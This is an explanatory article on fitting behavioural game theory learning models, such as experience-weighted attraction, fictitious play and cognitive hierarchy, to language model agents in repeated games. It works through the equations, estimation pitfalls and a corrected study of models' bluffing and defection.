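# Fitting behavioural game theory models to language model agents in repeated games

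## Repeated games and three accounts of how players adapt

A repeated game is a series of rounds in which the same players face the same choice, with the same payoffs, and can react to what happened before. Behavioural game theory studies how people actually play such games, rather than how perfectly rational players would. It describes their play with equations whose parameters researchers estimate from recorded choices. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also play these games. A prompt explains the rules and lists the earlier rounds, and the model answers with its next move. A language model used this way is called an agent, and researchers can estimate the same parameters from its choices.

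Economists have mathematical models of three ways a player in a repeated game might choose its next move, and some models combine them. The player may repeat the moves that have given it high payoffs so far. It may predict the opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves and choose the best response to that prediction. Or it may reason a limited number of steps about what the opponent is likely to think, regardless of past play.

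How an agent adapts matters wherever agents repeatedly bargain, set prices or share a resource with the same counterparts. A selling agent that repeats its best-paying price may hold a high price without representing its rival, while another holds the same price because it expects the rival to retaliate against a cut. The two agents behave alike until something changes. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) also raise the concern that people whose agents reason less deeply about others may lose out in negotiation or trading to people whose agents reason more deeply.

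Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated how much a human player could gain by knowing an opponent's learning rule. They fitted several learning models to six games, used each model to forecast the other players' choices in a seventh, and calculated how much a player's earnings would have changed by choosing the best reply to the forecast. In a number-guessing contest, their preferred model would have raised earnings by 49.9%. A model in which people repeat choices that have paid off would have lowered earnings by 7.2%, because its forecasts understated how fast the other players were changing.

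### Payoffs, equilibrium and the horizon

The game that the players repeat is called the stage game. Its payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of actions. The most studied stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, here with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
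| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what a player expects the others to do. In this game defection is dominant, meaning that it is the best response whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, although both players would earn three times as much if they both cooperated.

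*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts all games with two players and two actions by their equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma is dominance-solvable, meaning that eliminating inferior actions leaves a single outcome. Coordination games have two equilibria in which both players stick to one action, and the difficulty is arriving at the same one. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever is losing always wants to switch. Its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player randomises, showing heads half the time.

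In a repeated game with a finite horizon, the players know which round is the last. No later choice depends on what they do in that round, so a player who cares only about payoffs defects. Both players can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first. With an indefinite horizon, play continues after each round with some probability w. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total payoff of 3/(1 − w), and one who defects now expects 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating yields at least as much when w is one half or more, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average.

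A plan of this kind, which specifies a choice for every possible history, is called a repeated-game strategy. Cooperation of this sort is an equilibrium when w is high enough, but so are defection in every round and many patterns in between. Equilibrium theory therefore does not determine which equilibrium a given pair of players will reach, or how. Learning models are meant to explain how players reach one.

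### Repeating what has paid, or predicting the opponent

Reinforcement learning, as a model of play, is a rule that favours actions in proportion to what they have earned. The player needs no picture of the opponent and need not even know that there is one. (Engineers use the same name for a method of training AI systems, which is a different thing.)

In fictitious play, the player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, uses those frequencies as the probabilities of the opponent's next action, and picks the best response. If the opponent has cooperated in 15 of 20 rounds, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and defecting has one of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, so the player defects. The player's own past earnings do not affect the choice. Weighted fictitious play gives older rounds less weight than recent ones.

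Researchers long treated these as two different kinds of learning. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, showed that both are special cases of one rule, experience-weighted attraction or EWA. Each action j has an attraction A(j, t), a running score after round t. An experience weight N(t) keeps a discounted count of the rounds played:

N(t) = ρ · N(t−1) + 1

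Write π(j, t) for the payoff that action j earns, or would have earned, against what the opponent actually did in round t. Let I(j, t) equal 1 if the player chose j in that round and 0 if not. The attraction then changes as follows:

A(j, t) = { φ · N(t−1) · A(j, t−1) + [δ + (1 − δ) · I(j, t)] · π(j, t) } / N(t)

The square bracket equals 1 for the action that the player took and δ for every other action. So δ is the weight on forgone payoffs, the earnings that the player passed up by choosing something else. The parameter φ discounts old attractions, and ρ discounts the old experience count. Last comes the logit choice rule, which turns attractions into probabilities:

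P(j, t+1) = exp(λ · A(j, t)) / Σₖ exp(λ · A(k, t))

When λ is zero, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player picks the action with the higher attraction more reliably. With two actions, only the difference between their attractions matters.

Camerer and colleagues interpret each parameter psychologically. They link δ to imagination or regret, meaning how strongly a player considers whether another strategy would have done better, and also to how reliable the player's information about forgone payoffs is. A low φ may mean that the player forgets, or that the player knows the opponent is changing and deliberately discounts old evidence. The starting value N(0) acts like the strength of a prior opinion, so a larger N(0) makes the initial attractions persist longer as the player gains experience.

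The special cases follow by substitution. With δ = 0 the payoff term disappears for every action except the chosen one, and what remains is reinforcement. If ρ = 0 the attractions add up over time; if ρ = φ they are weighted averages. Now set δ = 1 and ρ = φ. Apart from a starting term that fades, the attraction becomes

A(j, t) = [π(j, t) + φ · π(j, t−1) + φ² · π(j, t−2) + …] / [1 + φ + φ² + …]

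Each term in the numerator is the payoff action j would have earned against one past move of the opponent. Grouping the terms by move gives the payoff against each move times that move's discounted frequency, which is exactly the expected payoff in weighted fictitious play. With φ = 1 all rounds count equally, as in standard fictitious play, and with φ = 0 the player responds only to the opponent's last move. A fitted δ of 1 means that the agent chooses as a player with weighted fictitious play beliefs would. Even a good fit cannot establish that the agent holds any beliefs, because the equation contains only payoffs.

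Notation varies between papers. Later work by the same economists writes φ(1 − κ) in place of ρ, so that κ = 0 gives averages and κ = 1 gives sums. Pangallo and colleagues write 1 − α for φ and β for λ. The choice between averaging and adding also changes what λ means. Starting from zero, twenty payoffs of 3 with φ = 0.9 produce an attraction of about 2.96 under averaging and 26.4 under adding, so the same λ describes a far more decisive player under adding. Estimates of λ from studies with different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

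### One update by hand

Suppose an agent starts the prisoner's dilemma with both attractions at 0, N(0) = 1, φ = ρ = 0.9 and λ = 2. It cooperates, and the opponent defects. The experience weight becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. Cooperation earned 0, so its attraction stays at 0. Defection would have earned 1, so its attraction becomes δ × 1/1.9, or about 0.53δ. The probability of defecting in the next round is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.53δ)), which is 0.50 for δ = 0, about 0.63 for δ = 0.5 and about 0.74 for δ = 1.

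The pure reinforcement learner has learnt nothing from being exploited, because its payoff of zero adds nothing to the score of cooperation and it ignores the 1 it could have had. This depends on where zero is set. If the sucker's payoff had been −1, the same learner would have moved away from cooperation. Camerer and colleagues subtract the game's lowest payoff from every payoff before fitting, which fixes the origin but makes the worst outcome neutral instead of negative.

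The same calculation for the other three possible outcomes of round one separates the rules more sharply.

| What happened in round one | Chance of defecting next, δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Agent cooperated, opponent defected | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Agent defected, opponent cooperated | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Both defected | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

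The entries in the right-hand column depend only on the opponent's move. Those in the column for δ = 0 depend heavily on the agent's own move, because only the chosen action gains anything. The two rules are easiest to distinguish in rounds of mutual cooperation and impossible to distinguish in rounds of mutual defection, because the forgone payoff in those rounds is zero. If the agent and its opponent both defect from the first round, even a long record provides almost no information about δ.

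The example starts both attractions at 0 for convenience. A true fictitious player could not start there, because no belief about the opponent gives defection an expected payoff of zero. A player who initially thought the opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect would start with attractions of 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and with λ = 2 would defect about 95% of the time in round one.

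### What the estimates look like for people

Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of three sets of experimental data and used them to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were around 0.5, meaning that people gave the payoffs they had missed about half the weight of the payoffs they had received. Estimates of φ were between about 0.8 and 1, and those of ρ ranged from 0 up to φ. The statistical comparison generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning in favour of the mixture, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Camerer and Ho's earlier version of the work, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), shows why the models should also be compared on data held back from estimation. Reinforcement models often fit the estimation data better than belief models but predicted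 the held-back data less well.

Human estimates vary too much to treat 0.5 as a constant. A later survey by Camerer and colleagues draws on about forty data sets, and the estimates from the twenty it plots are scattered across the range of possible parameters. Estimates for many of the games with mixed equilibria cluster near averaging reinforcement, where δ is low, and in these games reinforcement predicted as well as the full model. Part of that cluster may be an artefact of pooling data across players. The survey cites a study by Wilcox in which pooling players who differed from one another lowered the estimate of δ in games of this type. Comparing an agent with humans therefore requires human data from the same game, preferably estimated by a similar method.

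The scatter led them to a variant, self-tuning EWA, which computes the parameters from the player's experience instead of estimating them. For example, a "surprise index" compares the opponent's recent choices with earlier ones and lowers φ when they differ. Only λ remains to be estimated. Self-tuning EWA was the preferred model behind the 49.9% gain in the guessing contest.

The learning rule also determines whether play settles down. Pangallo and colleagues analysed a simplified form of EWA, which gives forgone payoffs full weight, across all two-by-two games. They found that quick learners in dominance-solvable games move directly to the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In games like Matching Pennies, quick learners cycle through best responses and may never stop, and some parameter values produce chaos. Fictitious play with equal weight on all rounds does converge in such games, but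 responding to the last move alone does not. A player who cycles and a player who randomises can both show heads half the time, so telling them apart requires looking at the order of their choices as well as the average frequency.

### Reasoning a limited number of steps

Both learning rules use past play, but a separate family of models starts with a player who has no history. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose without any strategic thought, usually at random. Each higher-level player assumes everyone else is exactly one level lower and chooses the best response, so level 1 responds to level 0, level 2 responds to level 1, and so on.

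Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, altered the expectation. A player who reasons k steps expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in their true proportions, but imagines nobody at step k or above. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

in which the single parameter τ is the average number of steps. They justify this shape by the limits of working memory, which should make each further step rarer relative to the one before. An average of 1.5 steps fitted data from many games. At that value about 22% of players do not think strategically, 33% reason one step, 25% two steps and 13% three. As k rises, a player's expectations in this model come closer to the truth. In level-k they drift further from it, because a level-5 player expects a world made up of level-4 players.

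A small game shows the machinery. Camerer and colleagues take it from an experiment by Warglien and co-authors.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays X** | 60, 20 | 60, 10 |
| **Row plays Y** | 80, 20 | 10, 10 |

A row player at level 1 expects the column player to choose at random, so Y is worth (80 + 10)/2 = 45 and the player chooses X for a certain 60. A row player at level 2 notices that L always pays the column player more than R, expects L, and chooses Y for 80. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% random players and 60% one-step players. The chance of L is then 80% and Y is worth 66, so the player chooses Y. With τ = 0.5, a two-step player expects mostly random opponents, Y is worth only about 57, and the player chooses X. In this model, the choice therefore depends on both the number of steps and the player's beliefs about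 the population.

In the experiment, 70% of people chose X. When the experimenters asked players to predict the column player's move before choosing, 70% chose Y. Camerer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the question made everyone do one more step of thinking. If they are right, asking players for a forecast may change the behaviour under study.

Suppose the column player chooses L in each of the first twenty rounds. A level-1 row player picks X in round one because an expected payoff of 60 is higher than one of 45. The theory has no rule for revising these expectations, so the player picks X again in round twenty-one, despite having seen L every time. Camerer, Ho and Chong write in *Behavioural Game Theory* that they designed the cognitive hierarchy for games played once, where planning for future rounds has no place, and to supply starting values for learning models.

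Using steps of reasoning to set the initial attractions, which EWA then updates, is the simplest way to extend level-k models to repeated play. Other models use the levels throughout the game. In *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*, level-0 players adjust to past play, while higher-level players revise their beliefs about their opponents' levels and may change their own level from round to round. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, apply the levels to strategies for the whole repeated game instead of choices in single rounds, and study the prisoner's dilemma with an indefinite horizon. A level-1 player then responds to a strategy for the whole game, so cooperation can be a best response, which it never is in a single round. A level assigned to an agent in a repeated game therefore means little unless the study also specifies how it carries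 over from one round to the next.

### Players who expect the opponent to learn

An EWA player learns from the opponent's moves but never considers that the opponent is learning too. Nor does such a player use any information about the opponent's payoffs. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, whose journal version followed in 2002, divide the players into two groups to repair this. Adaptive players follow EWA. Sophisticated players use EWA to forecast the adaptive ones, work out what other sophisticated players will do, and respond to the blend:

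A(j) = Σₖ [α′ · P(k | sophisticated) + (1 − α′) · P(k | adaptive)] · π(j, k)

Here k runs over the opponent's possible actions, and α′ is the share of players that sophisticated players believe are sophisticated. The true share, α, is a separate parameter, so the model allows for overconfidence. If both equal 1, all players anticipate each other's choices and the model becomes an equilibrium with some noise in the choices. If α is 0, the model is plain EWA.

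In the guessing contest, the estimated share of sophisticated players rose with practice, from 24% among people new to the game to 77% among people playing a second ten-round game. The new players who were sophisticated behaved as though nobody else was, while those in the second game behaved as though 41% of players were. Camerer and colleagues describe this as learning about learning. They also suggest, but do not pursue, a link to the step models in which step 0 is an EWA learner, step 1 best responds to step 0, step 2 best responds to step 1, and so on.

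A sophisticated player who will meet the same opponent again has a further option, which is to give up money now in order to change what the opponent learns. This is strategic teaching. The test case was a lending game. In each of eight periods a new lender, who has seen everything so far, decides whether to lend to the same borrower. Without a loan both earn 10. If the borrower repays, the lender earns 40 and the borrower 60; if the borrower defaults, the lender loses 100 and the borrower earns 150. (A few borrowers had different payoffs that made repayment the better choice, and lenders could not tell who they were.)

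If defaulting in the seventh period rules out a loan in the eighth, an ordinary borrower who defaults earns 150 + 10 = 160 over the two periods. A borrower who repays earns 60 now, then 150 in the eighth period by defaulting on another loan, or 10 if no loan is offered. If the probability of another loan is q, repaying is better only if q exceeds about 64%. Repayment is easier to justify earlier in the sequence, when there are more future loans to protect. In the experiments, borrowers rarely defaulted in the early periods and usually did so in periods seven and eight if they still got a loan. Lenders learnt over many sequences to stop lending near the end.

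The fitted teaching model classed 89% of borrowers as teachers and predicted 75.8% of choices in the held-out data, compared with 72.3% for a noisy equilibrium model with fully strategic players. The gap is modest, but the equilibrium model's figure depended on the assumption that 91% of the borrowers with ordinary payoffs acted as though they preferred to repay. Because the model treated repayment as a preference rather than an investment, it failed to predict the jump in defaults at the end. Chong, Camerer and Ho later allowed the long-run players to differ in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, with some myopic and others teaching.

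### The twenty-first round

Suppose the agent and its opponent cooperate for twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the parameters of the worked update. A reinforcement learner has earned 3 in every round and never tried defecting, so its chance of defecting in round twenty-one is about 0.3%. A player with δ = 0.5, near the human average, defects with probability 27%. A weighted fictitious player is very confident that its opponent will cooperate, so it expects 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, and defects with probability 98%. Such a player would be unlikely to have cooperated for twenty rounds. A level-k player who reasons about single rounds defects in every round if its level is 1 or higher, because defection is dominant and past play doesn't affect its choice.

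A player who teaches may well cooperate, which makes it look like a reinforcement learner. Two changes to the game would distinguish the two. If the players know that round twenty-one is the last, the teacher defects in that round because it has no future cooperation to protect, while the reinforcement learner continues as before. If the experimenter raises the reward for defecting against a cooperator, the teacher reconsiders whether to cooperate, but the reinforcement learner does not react because it has never received that payoff.

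Whether a player can teach its opponent to cooperate depends on how the opponent learns. A fictitious player defects whatever it expects the other player to do, so repeated cooperation won't change its behaviour. A player can influence a reinforcement learner by answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, because the learner then earns 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

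Suppose the agent cooperates in round twenty-one and the opponent defects. The reinforcement learner's chance of defecting in round twenty-two rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. The fictitious player's chance falls from 98.1% to 97.7%, because defecting gains less against an opponent who may defect too. Neither rule retaliates, yet retaliation sustains cooperation when the horizon is indefinite. EWA in its usual form scores the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and it can reinforce a plan such as "do what the opponent did last time" only if the researcher adds it to the options.

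## How a model is fitted to a language model's choices

A learning model such as EWA assigns a probability to every choice an agent could make. Fitting the model means searching for the parameter values that make the agent's actual choices most probable. The search returns parameter values even when the model is wrong, so most of the work is checking the result.

### From choices to a likelihood

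Researchers start from a record of every round: both players' actions, the payoffs, what the prompt showed the agent, and the full text of its answer. They feed the history before each round into a candidate model and note the probability that it gives to the agent's next action. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Because such products quickly become tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead:

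LL(θ) = Σₜ ln P(aₜ | history before round t; θ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t and θ stands for the parameters. The log-likelihood is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. A useful baseline for a game with two actions is to assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives a log-likelihood of ln 0.5, or about −0.69, per choice.

In the worked update of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's chance of defecting in round two was 0.50 for δ = 0, 0.63 for δ = 0.5 and 0.74 for δ = 1. If the agent does defect in round two, the log-likelihoods for these three values are about −0.69, −0.46 and −0.30. If the opponent also defects in that round and the agent defects again in round three, the totals become −1.08, −0.76 and −0.52. Full weight on forgone payoffs (δ = 1) then fits best, but the evidence is weak, because the two defections are less than twice as probable under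 δ = 1 as under δ = 0. If the agent had cooperated in round two instead, the log-likelihoods after that round would have been −0.69, −0.99 and −1.35, and δ = 0 would have fitted best.

### Comparing models and checking the best one

EWA contains reinforcement and weighted fictitious play as special cases, so it can never fit the same data worse than they do. One way to compare the models fairly is to penalise each extra parameter, as the Bayesian information criterion does. The criterion equals k · ln n − 2 · LL for a model with k parameters, n choices and log-likelihood LL, and lower values are better. With 100 choices, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3 to lower the criterion.

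Held-out prediction is a more direct test. Researchers fit the model to some of the games and calculate its log-likelihood on the others. They should keep each game whole when dividing the data, because the choices in a missing round can often be inferred from the rounds just before and after it.

Parameter recovery tests the fitting procedure. Researchers choose parameter values, simulate players who follow the model exactly, and fit the model to the simulated choices. If the estimates are far from the chosen values, estimates from a real agent with the same number of choices are unreliable. Accurate recovery shows that the procedure works when players follow the model, but it doesn't show that the real agent follows it.

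A generative check tests a fitted model by letting it play the game by itself. *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data* (Ichimura and Bracht, 2001) distinguishes forecasting a player's next choice from the real history and predicting the whole path of play from the starting conditions. A model can do the first well and the second badly. For example, if an agent cooperates and defects in long streaks, the rule "repeat the last action" forecasts nearly every choice correctly, because each forecast uses the agent's real last action. But if the rule plays by itself, it repeats its first action forever. Models fitted to DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 failed a check of this kind in games against opponents of known reasoning depth.

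These comparisons rank only the candidates the researcher included. Strategy frequency estimation has a similar limit, because it uses likelihood to estimate how much play follows each strategy on a fixed list.

### When different rules predict the same choices

Parameters are identified if no other values would give the observed choices the same probabilities. They may not be identified when an agent defects in every round. Suppose its opponent always cooperates, so that defecting earns 5 and cooperating would have earned 3. If both attractions start at 0 and ρ = φ, the gap between them is proportional to 5 − 3δ, and choice probabilities depend on λ times that gap. A reinforcement learner with δ = 0 and λ = 2 therefore has the same chance of defecting in every round as a player with δ = 1 and λ = 5. Under mutual defection, δ has no effect.

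The likelihood also keeps rising as λ grows, so the search never reaches a best value. A rule that always defects and learns nothing gives each of these choices a probability of 1, and no learning model can fit them better. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000) make the general point in *Estimating learning models from experimental data* that when a player sees at once that one action is best, the data hardly vary and provide little basis for estimating a learning rule. More rounds of the same game will not help, so the experimenter has to change the payoffs or the opponent until the agent changes its behaviour.

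Some parameters are also hard to estimate in games with more varied play. Ichimura and Bracht studied EWA in Matching Pennies and found a ridge in the likelihood, a line of parameter values along which the product λδ stays the same and the fit hardly changes. If λ is zero, the player randomises equally whatever the other parameters are, so the data cannot identify them. Equal randomising is also the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, so the choices of a player who follows the equilibrium exactly do not show how it learns.

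Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players with known learning rules and applied four statistical methods meant to identify the rules. All four had difficulty telling the rules apart. A likely reason is that different rules can predict similar behaviour. In an experiment by Feltovich (2000), reported in *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, reinforcement and belief models made qualitatively similar predictions. James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, simulated EWA players in a bidding task where a randomly drawn price settles each trade. They tried six values of κ, the parameter that moves EWA from averaging payoffs to adding them. For five of the six, the bidding tendencies of reinforcement learners and fictitious-play learners were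 statistically indistinguishable after 50 rounds. Players with identical parameters often ended up with significantly different tendencies because they had met different random prices.

The decision rule may also change during the experiment. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon gathered additional kinds of data from human players and found support for the idea that they switch decision rules as they gain experience. A single set of parameters fitted to the whole record would average the behaviour before and after the switch.

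Pooling players who behave differently can lower estimates of δ, and Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that the resulting bias towards reinforcement can be severe. Suppose that half the players in Matching Pennies always show heads and the other half always show tails. Nobody learns, but in the pooled record each player's last choice predicts the next one perfectly, and the opponents' moves predict nothing. A belief model responds only to the opponent's moves, so it cannot reproduce this persistence, but a reinforcement model can because it raises the score of whatever the player chose.

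Estimating each player separately avoids pooling but leaves too few choices per player. Researchers usually compromise by treating each player's parameters as draws from a distribution and estimating that distribution. Wilcox found that this greatly reduces the bias even when the assumed distribution is wrong. In simulations by Cabrales and García-Fontes, it gave estimates with little or no bias from records of ordinary length, while methods that ignored differences between players could be seriously biased.

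### Asking for beliefs as well as choices

If choices alone cannot distinguish between two rules, researchers can ask players what they expect. In *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, 28 people played a two-action constant-sum game 60 times against the same opponent. A model based on players' stated beliefs fitted 20 of the 28 better than a reinforcement model did.

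In the October 2026 version of their paper, Gill and Rosokha use beliefs to identify levels of reasoning in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of their 394 students played 25 repeated games, and before each game picked one of ten strategies to use throughout it, such as Always Defect or Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, the students also estimated how often other people picked each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. Gill and Rosokha defined level 0 as picking one of the ten strategies at random, and looked for students at levels 1 and 2.

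Beliefs can distinguish players who make the same choice. For example, two students chose Always Defect but had different expectations of their opponents. One was certain that everyone else would choose it too, which is a level-2 belief. A level-1 player with the same payoffs would have made the same choice but expected opponents to choose at random. The other student expected half of the opponents to always defect and half to answer each defection with two of their own. That belief fits neither level, so Gill and Rosokha left the student unclassified.

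Their method needs a tolerance for error, which is the share of the best available payoff that a player can give up and still fit a level. Almost nobody fits the theory if the tolerance is too small, and almost everybody fits both levels if it is too large. They chose the tolerance that placed the most students in exactly one level, which was about 11% in the first game. Even then, 15% of students fitted only level 1, 20% only level 2, 35% both and 31% neither. By the last game, 8% fitted only level 1 and 33% only level 2. Most students' levels remained ambiguous or undefined even though the study was carefully designed and had data on beliefs as well as choices, so a level inferred from an agent's choices alone deserves less confidence.

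Asking for a forecast can alter the choice that follows, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Warglien and co-authors. Gill and Rosokha avoided this in the first game by asking students about their beliefs, without warning, after they had picked a strategy. With a language model, researchers can copy the conversation at any round, ask for the forecast in the copy, and continue the original game undisturbed.

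### Copies, temperature and labels

Each person in an experiment is a different learner, whereas repeated runs of one language model all use the same learner. The runs differ only because of random sampling, the opponent's moves and any changes to the prompt. With sampling noise switched off and a scripted opponent, forty runs would be nearly identical and would hold about as much information as one. More runs give a more precise estimate for that model with that prompt, but they provide no evidence about how language models in general behave.

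For claims about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) planned to correlate two strategic abilities across seven models but had usable data on both abilities for only four. With four data points, an exact permutation test cannot produce a p-value below 0.083, however strong the correlation. For estimates within a single model, they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole games, because rounds within a game depend on one another.

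Copies of a language model make a player's initial attractions easier to estimate. Ichimura and Bracht found that estimating these requires many players rather than many rounds, because their effect fades during a game. A researcher can restart a language model as often as needed, whereas a person who has played once is no longer a beginner. Pooling runs of one model under one prompt should also cause less of the bias that Wilcox described, but pooling several models reintroduces it.

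The fitted λ also depends on the sampling temperature, T. A language model gives a score to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as the logit choice rule, using 1/T in place of λ. If an agent answers with a single token, and its scores for the two actions differ by c times the difference in their attractions, the fitted λ is c/T. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the fitted λ, even though the agent's scores stay the same. Changing the units of the payoffs also changes the fitted λ, since multiplying every payoff by ten divides it by ten.

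The temperature may matter less in practice than the formula implies. Pechon-Elkins and Chun saw no trend in how often Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed across four temperatures between 0.3 and 1, though they ran only ten games at each. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found very little difference between temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2.

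Horowitz and Plonsky also noticed that their agents, particularly the GPT ones, somewhat favoured whichever option came first in the prompt. They balanced the order across runs, which cancels the bias in the average but not in a fitted learning model. If agents lean towards cooperation in half the runs because it came first, and towards defection in the other half, pooling the runs creates two persistent groups, like the players who always show heads or tails, and makes reinforcement look stronger than it is. Researchers can prevent this by adding a constant to the choice rule for the option listed first.

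### Similar averages, different processes

The main experiment by Horowitz and Plonsky, which had no opponent, shows that an average can be misleading. Agents based on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 110 people, chose 100 times between two options and saw after each choice what both had paid. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky one paid 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. The risky option loses on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the agents between 74% and 90%. Both groups seemed to give too little weight to the rare loss.

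After that loss, the agents mostly avoided the risky option in the next round and returned to it one round later, whereas people were most likely to choose it three rounds after the loss and then gradually became warier. A rule that picks whatever paid best in the previous round, which in EWA means δ = 1 and φ = 0, matched 78% to 91% of the agents' choices across four tasks, compared with 67% of people's. This rule picks the risky option about 90% of the time because that option wins nine rounds in ten.

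Even this description does not cover every agent. Another rule, win-stay lose-shift, changes option whenever the last payoff was not positive. In the task above, this rule and the previous-round rule each matched 91% of GPT-4o mini's choices when it played in an ordinary chat format. Their accuracy differed in a task with a rare gain, where the safe option paid 0 and the risky one lost 1 nine times in ten and otherwise won 10. Win-stay lose-shift matched 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices in this task, and the previous-round rule only 56%. Since neither 0 nor −1 is positive, an agent following win-stay lose-shift alternates between the options in almost every round. Its choices can therefore look like indifference, and GPT-4o mini chose the risky option 49% of the time.

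Horowitz and Plonsky tested two inexpensive models from 2024, running 40 copies of each model for each format in each task. Their results are therefore good evidence about those two models but weak evidence about any others.

### Quantal response equilibrium and a corrected study

Many studies of language models estimate λ without a learning rule, using quantal response equilibrium. Every player follows the logit choice rule, and the expected payoffs in that rule are calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities. The probabilities must therefore be consistent with one another. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let c be each player's probability of cooperating. Defecting earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so its expected advantage is 1 + c, and the equilibrium satisfies

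c = 1 / (1 + exp(λ · (1 + c)))

With λ = 0, the players choose at random and c is 0.5. With λ = 1 it is about 0.23, and with λ = 2 about 0.10. As λ grows, play approaches mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium. No value of λ produces cooperation more than half the time, so an agent that usually cooperates will get an estimate of λ = 0, and the fitted model will predict that it cooperates only half the time.

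Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a model that combines noisy choice with the cognitive hierarchy to 22 language models in 13 one-shot games. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ranked highest in most of the games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun object that such rankings may reflect simple tendencies towards one action or software faults unless researchers rule these out. Their concern is reasonable, since their 2026 audit corrects the first release of their own study.

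The study covers 1,855 games among seven models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, and models that reason at length before answering often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The parser, the program that extracts a move from the text, then silently filled in a fixed action. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it filled in defection, which accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's recorded moves. The first release had described the result as strategically timed defection and reported a λ of 1.10. In an auction, the parser filled in the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly.

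The bluffing game Strategic Claim was affected most. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold for challenging the opponent's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. Catching a bluff earns 4 and a false accusation loses 2, so challenging a claim that is a bluff with probability p has an expected value of 4p − 2(1 − p), which is zero when p = 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players holding 1 or 2 always bluff and the rest are honest, which keeps p at 1/3 for every claim worth challenging. The bluff rate among players holding 1, 2 or 3 is therefore 2/3.

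The first release gave the equilibrium bluff rate as 0.340, calculated from payoffs that the game did not use. The recorded bluff rate in the last two rounds was 0.344, and the first release reported that the models had converged on equilibrium. The two rates were close only by accident, as the recorded rate included the parser's substitute moves, which are never bluffs. These made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. Among genuine answers, the bluff rate in those rounds was 0.515.

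Pechon-Elkins and Chun then compared several explanations of the decision to bluff with a 1, 2 or 3. They fitted each to 70% of the games and tested it on the rest. The simplest was a single bluff rate for each model, with no strategy. The last three columns give the average log-likelihood per held-out choice, where a coin flip scores −0.693.

| Model | Bluff rate | Model's own fitted rate | Equilibrium average of 2/3 | Quantal response |
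|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.63 | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 |
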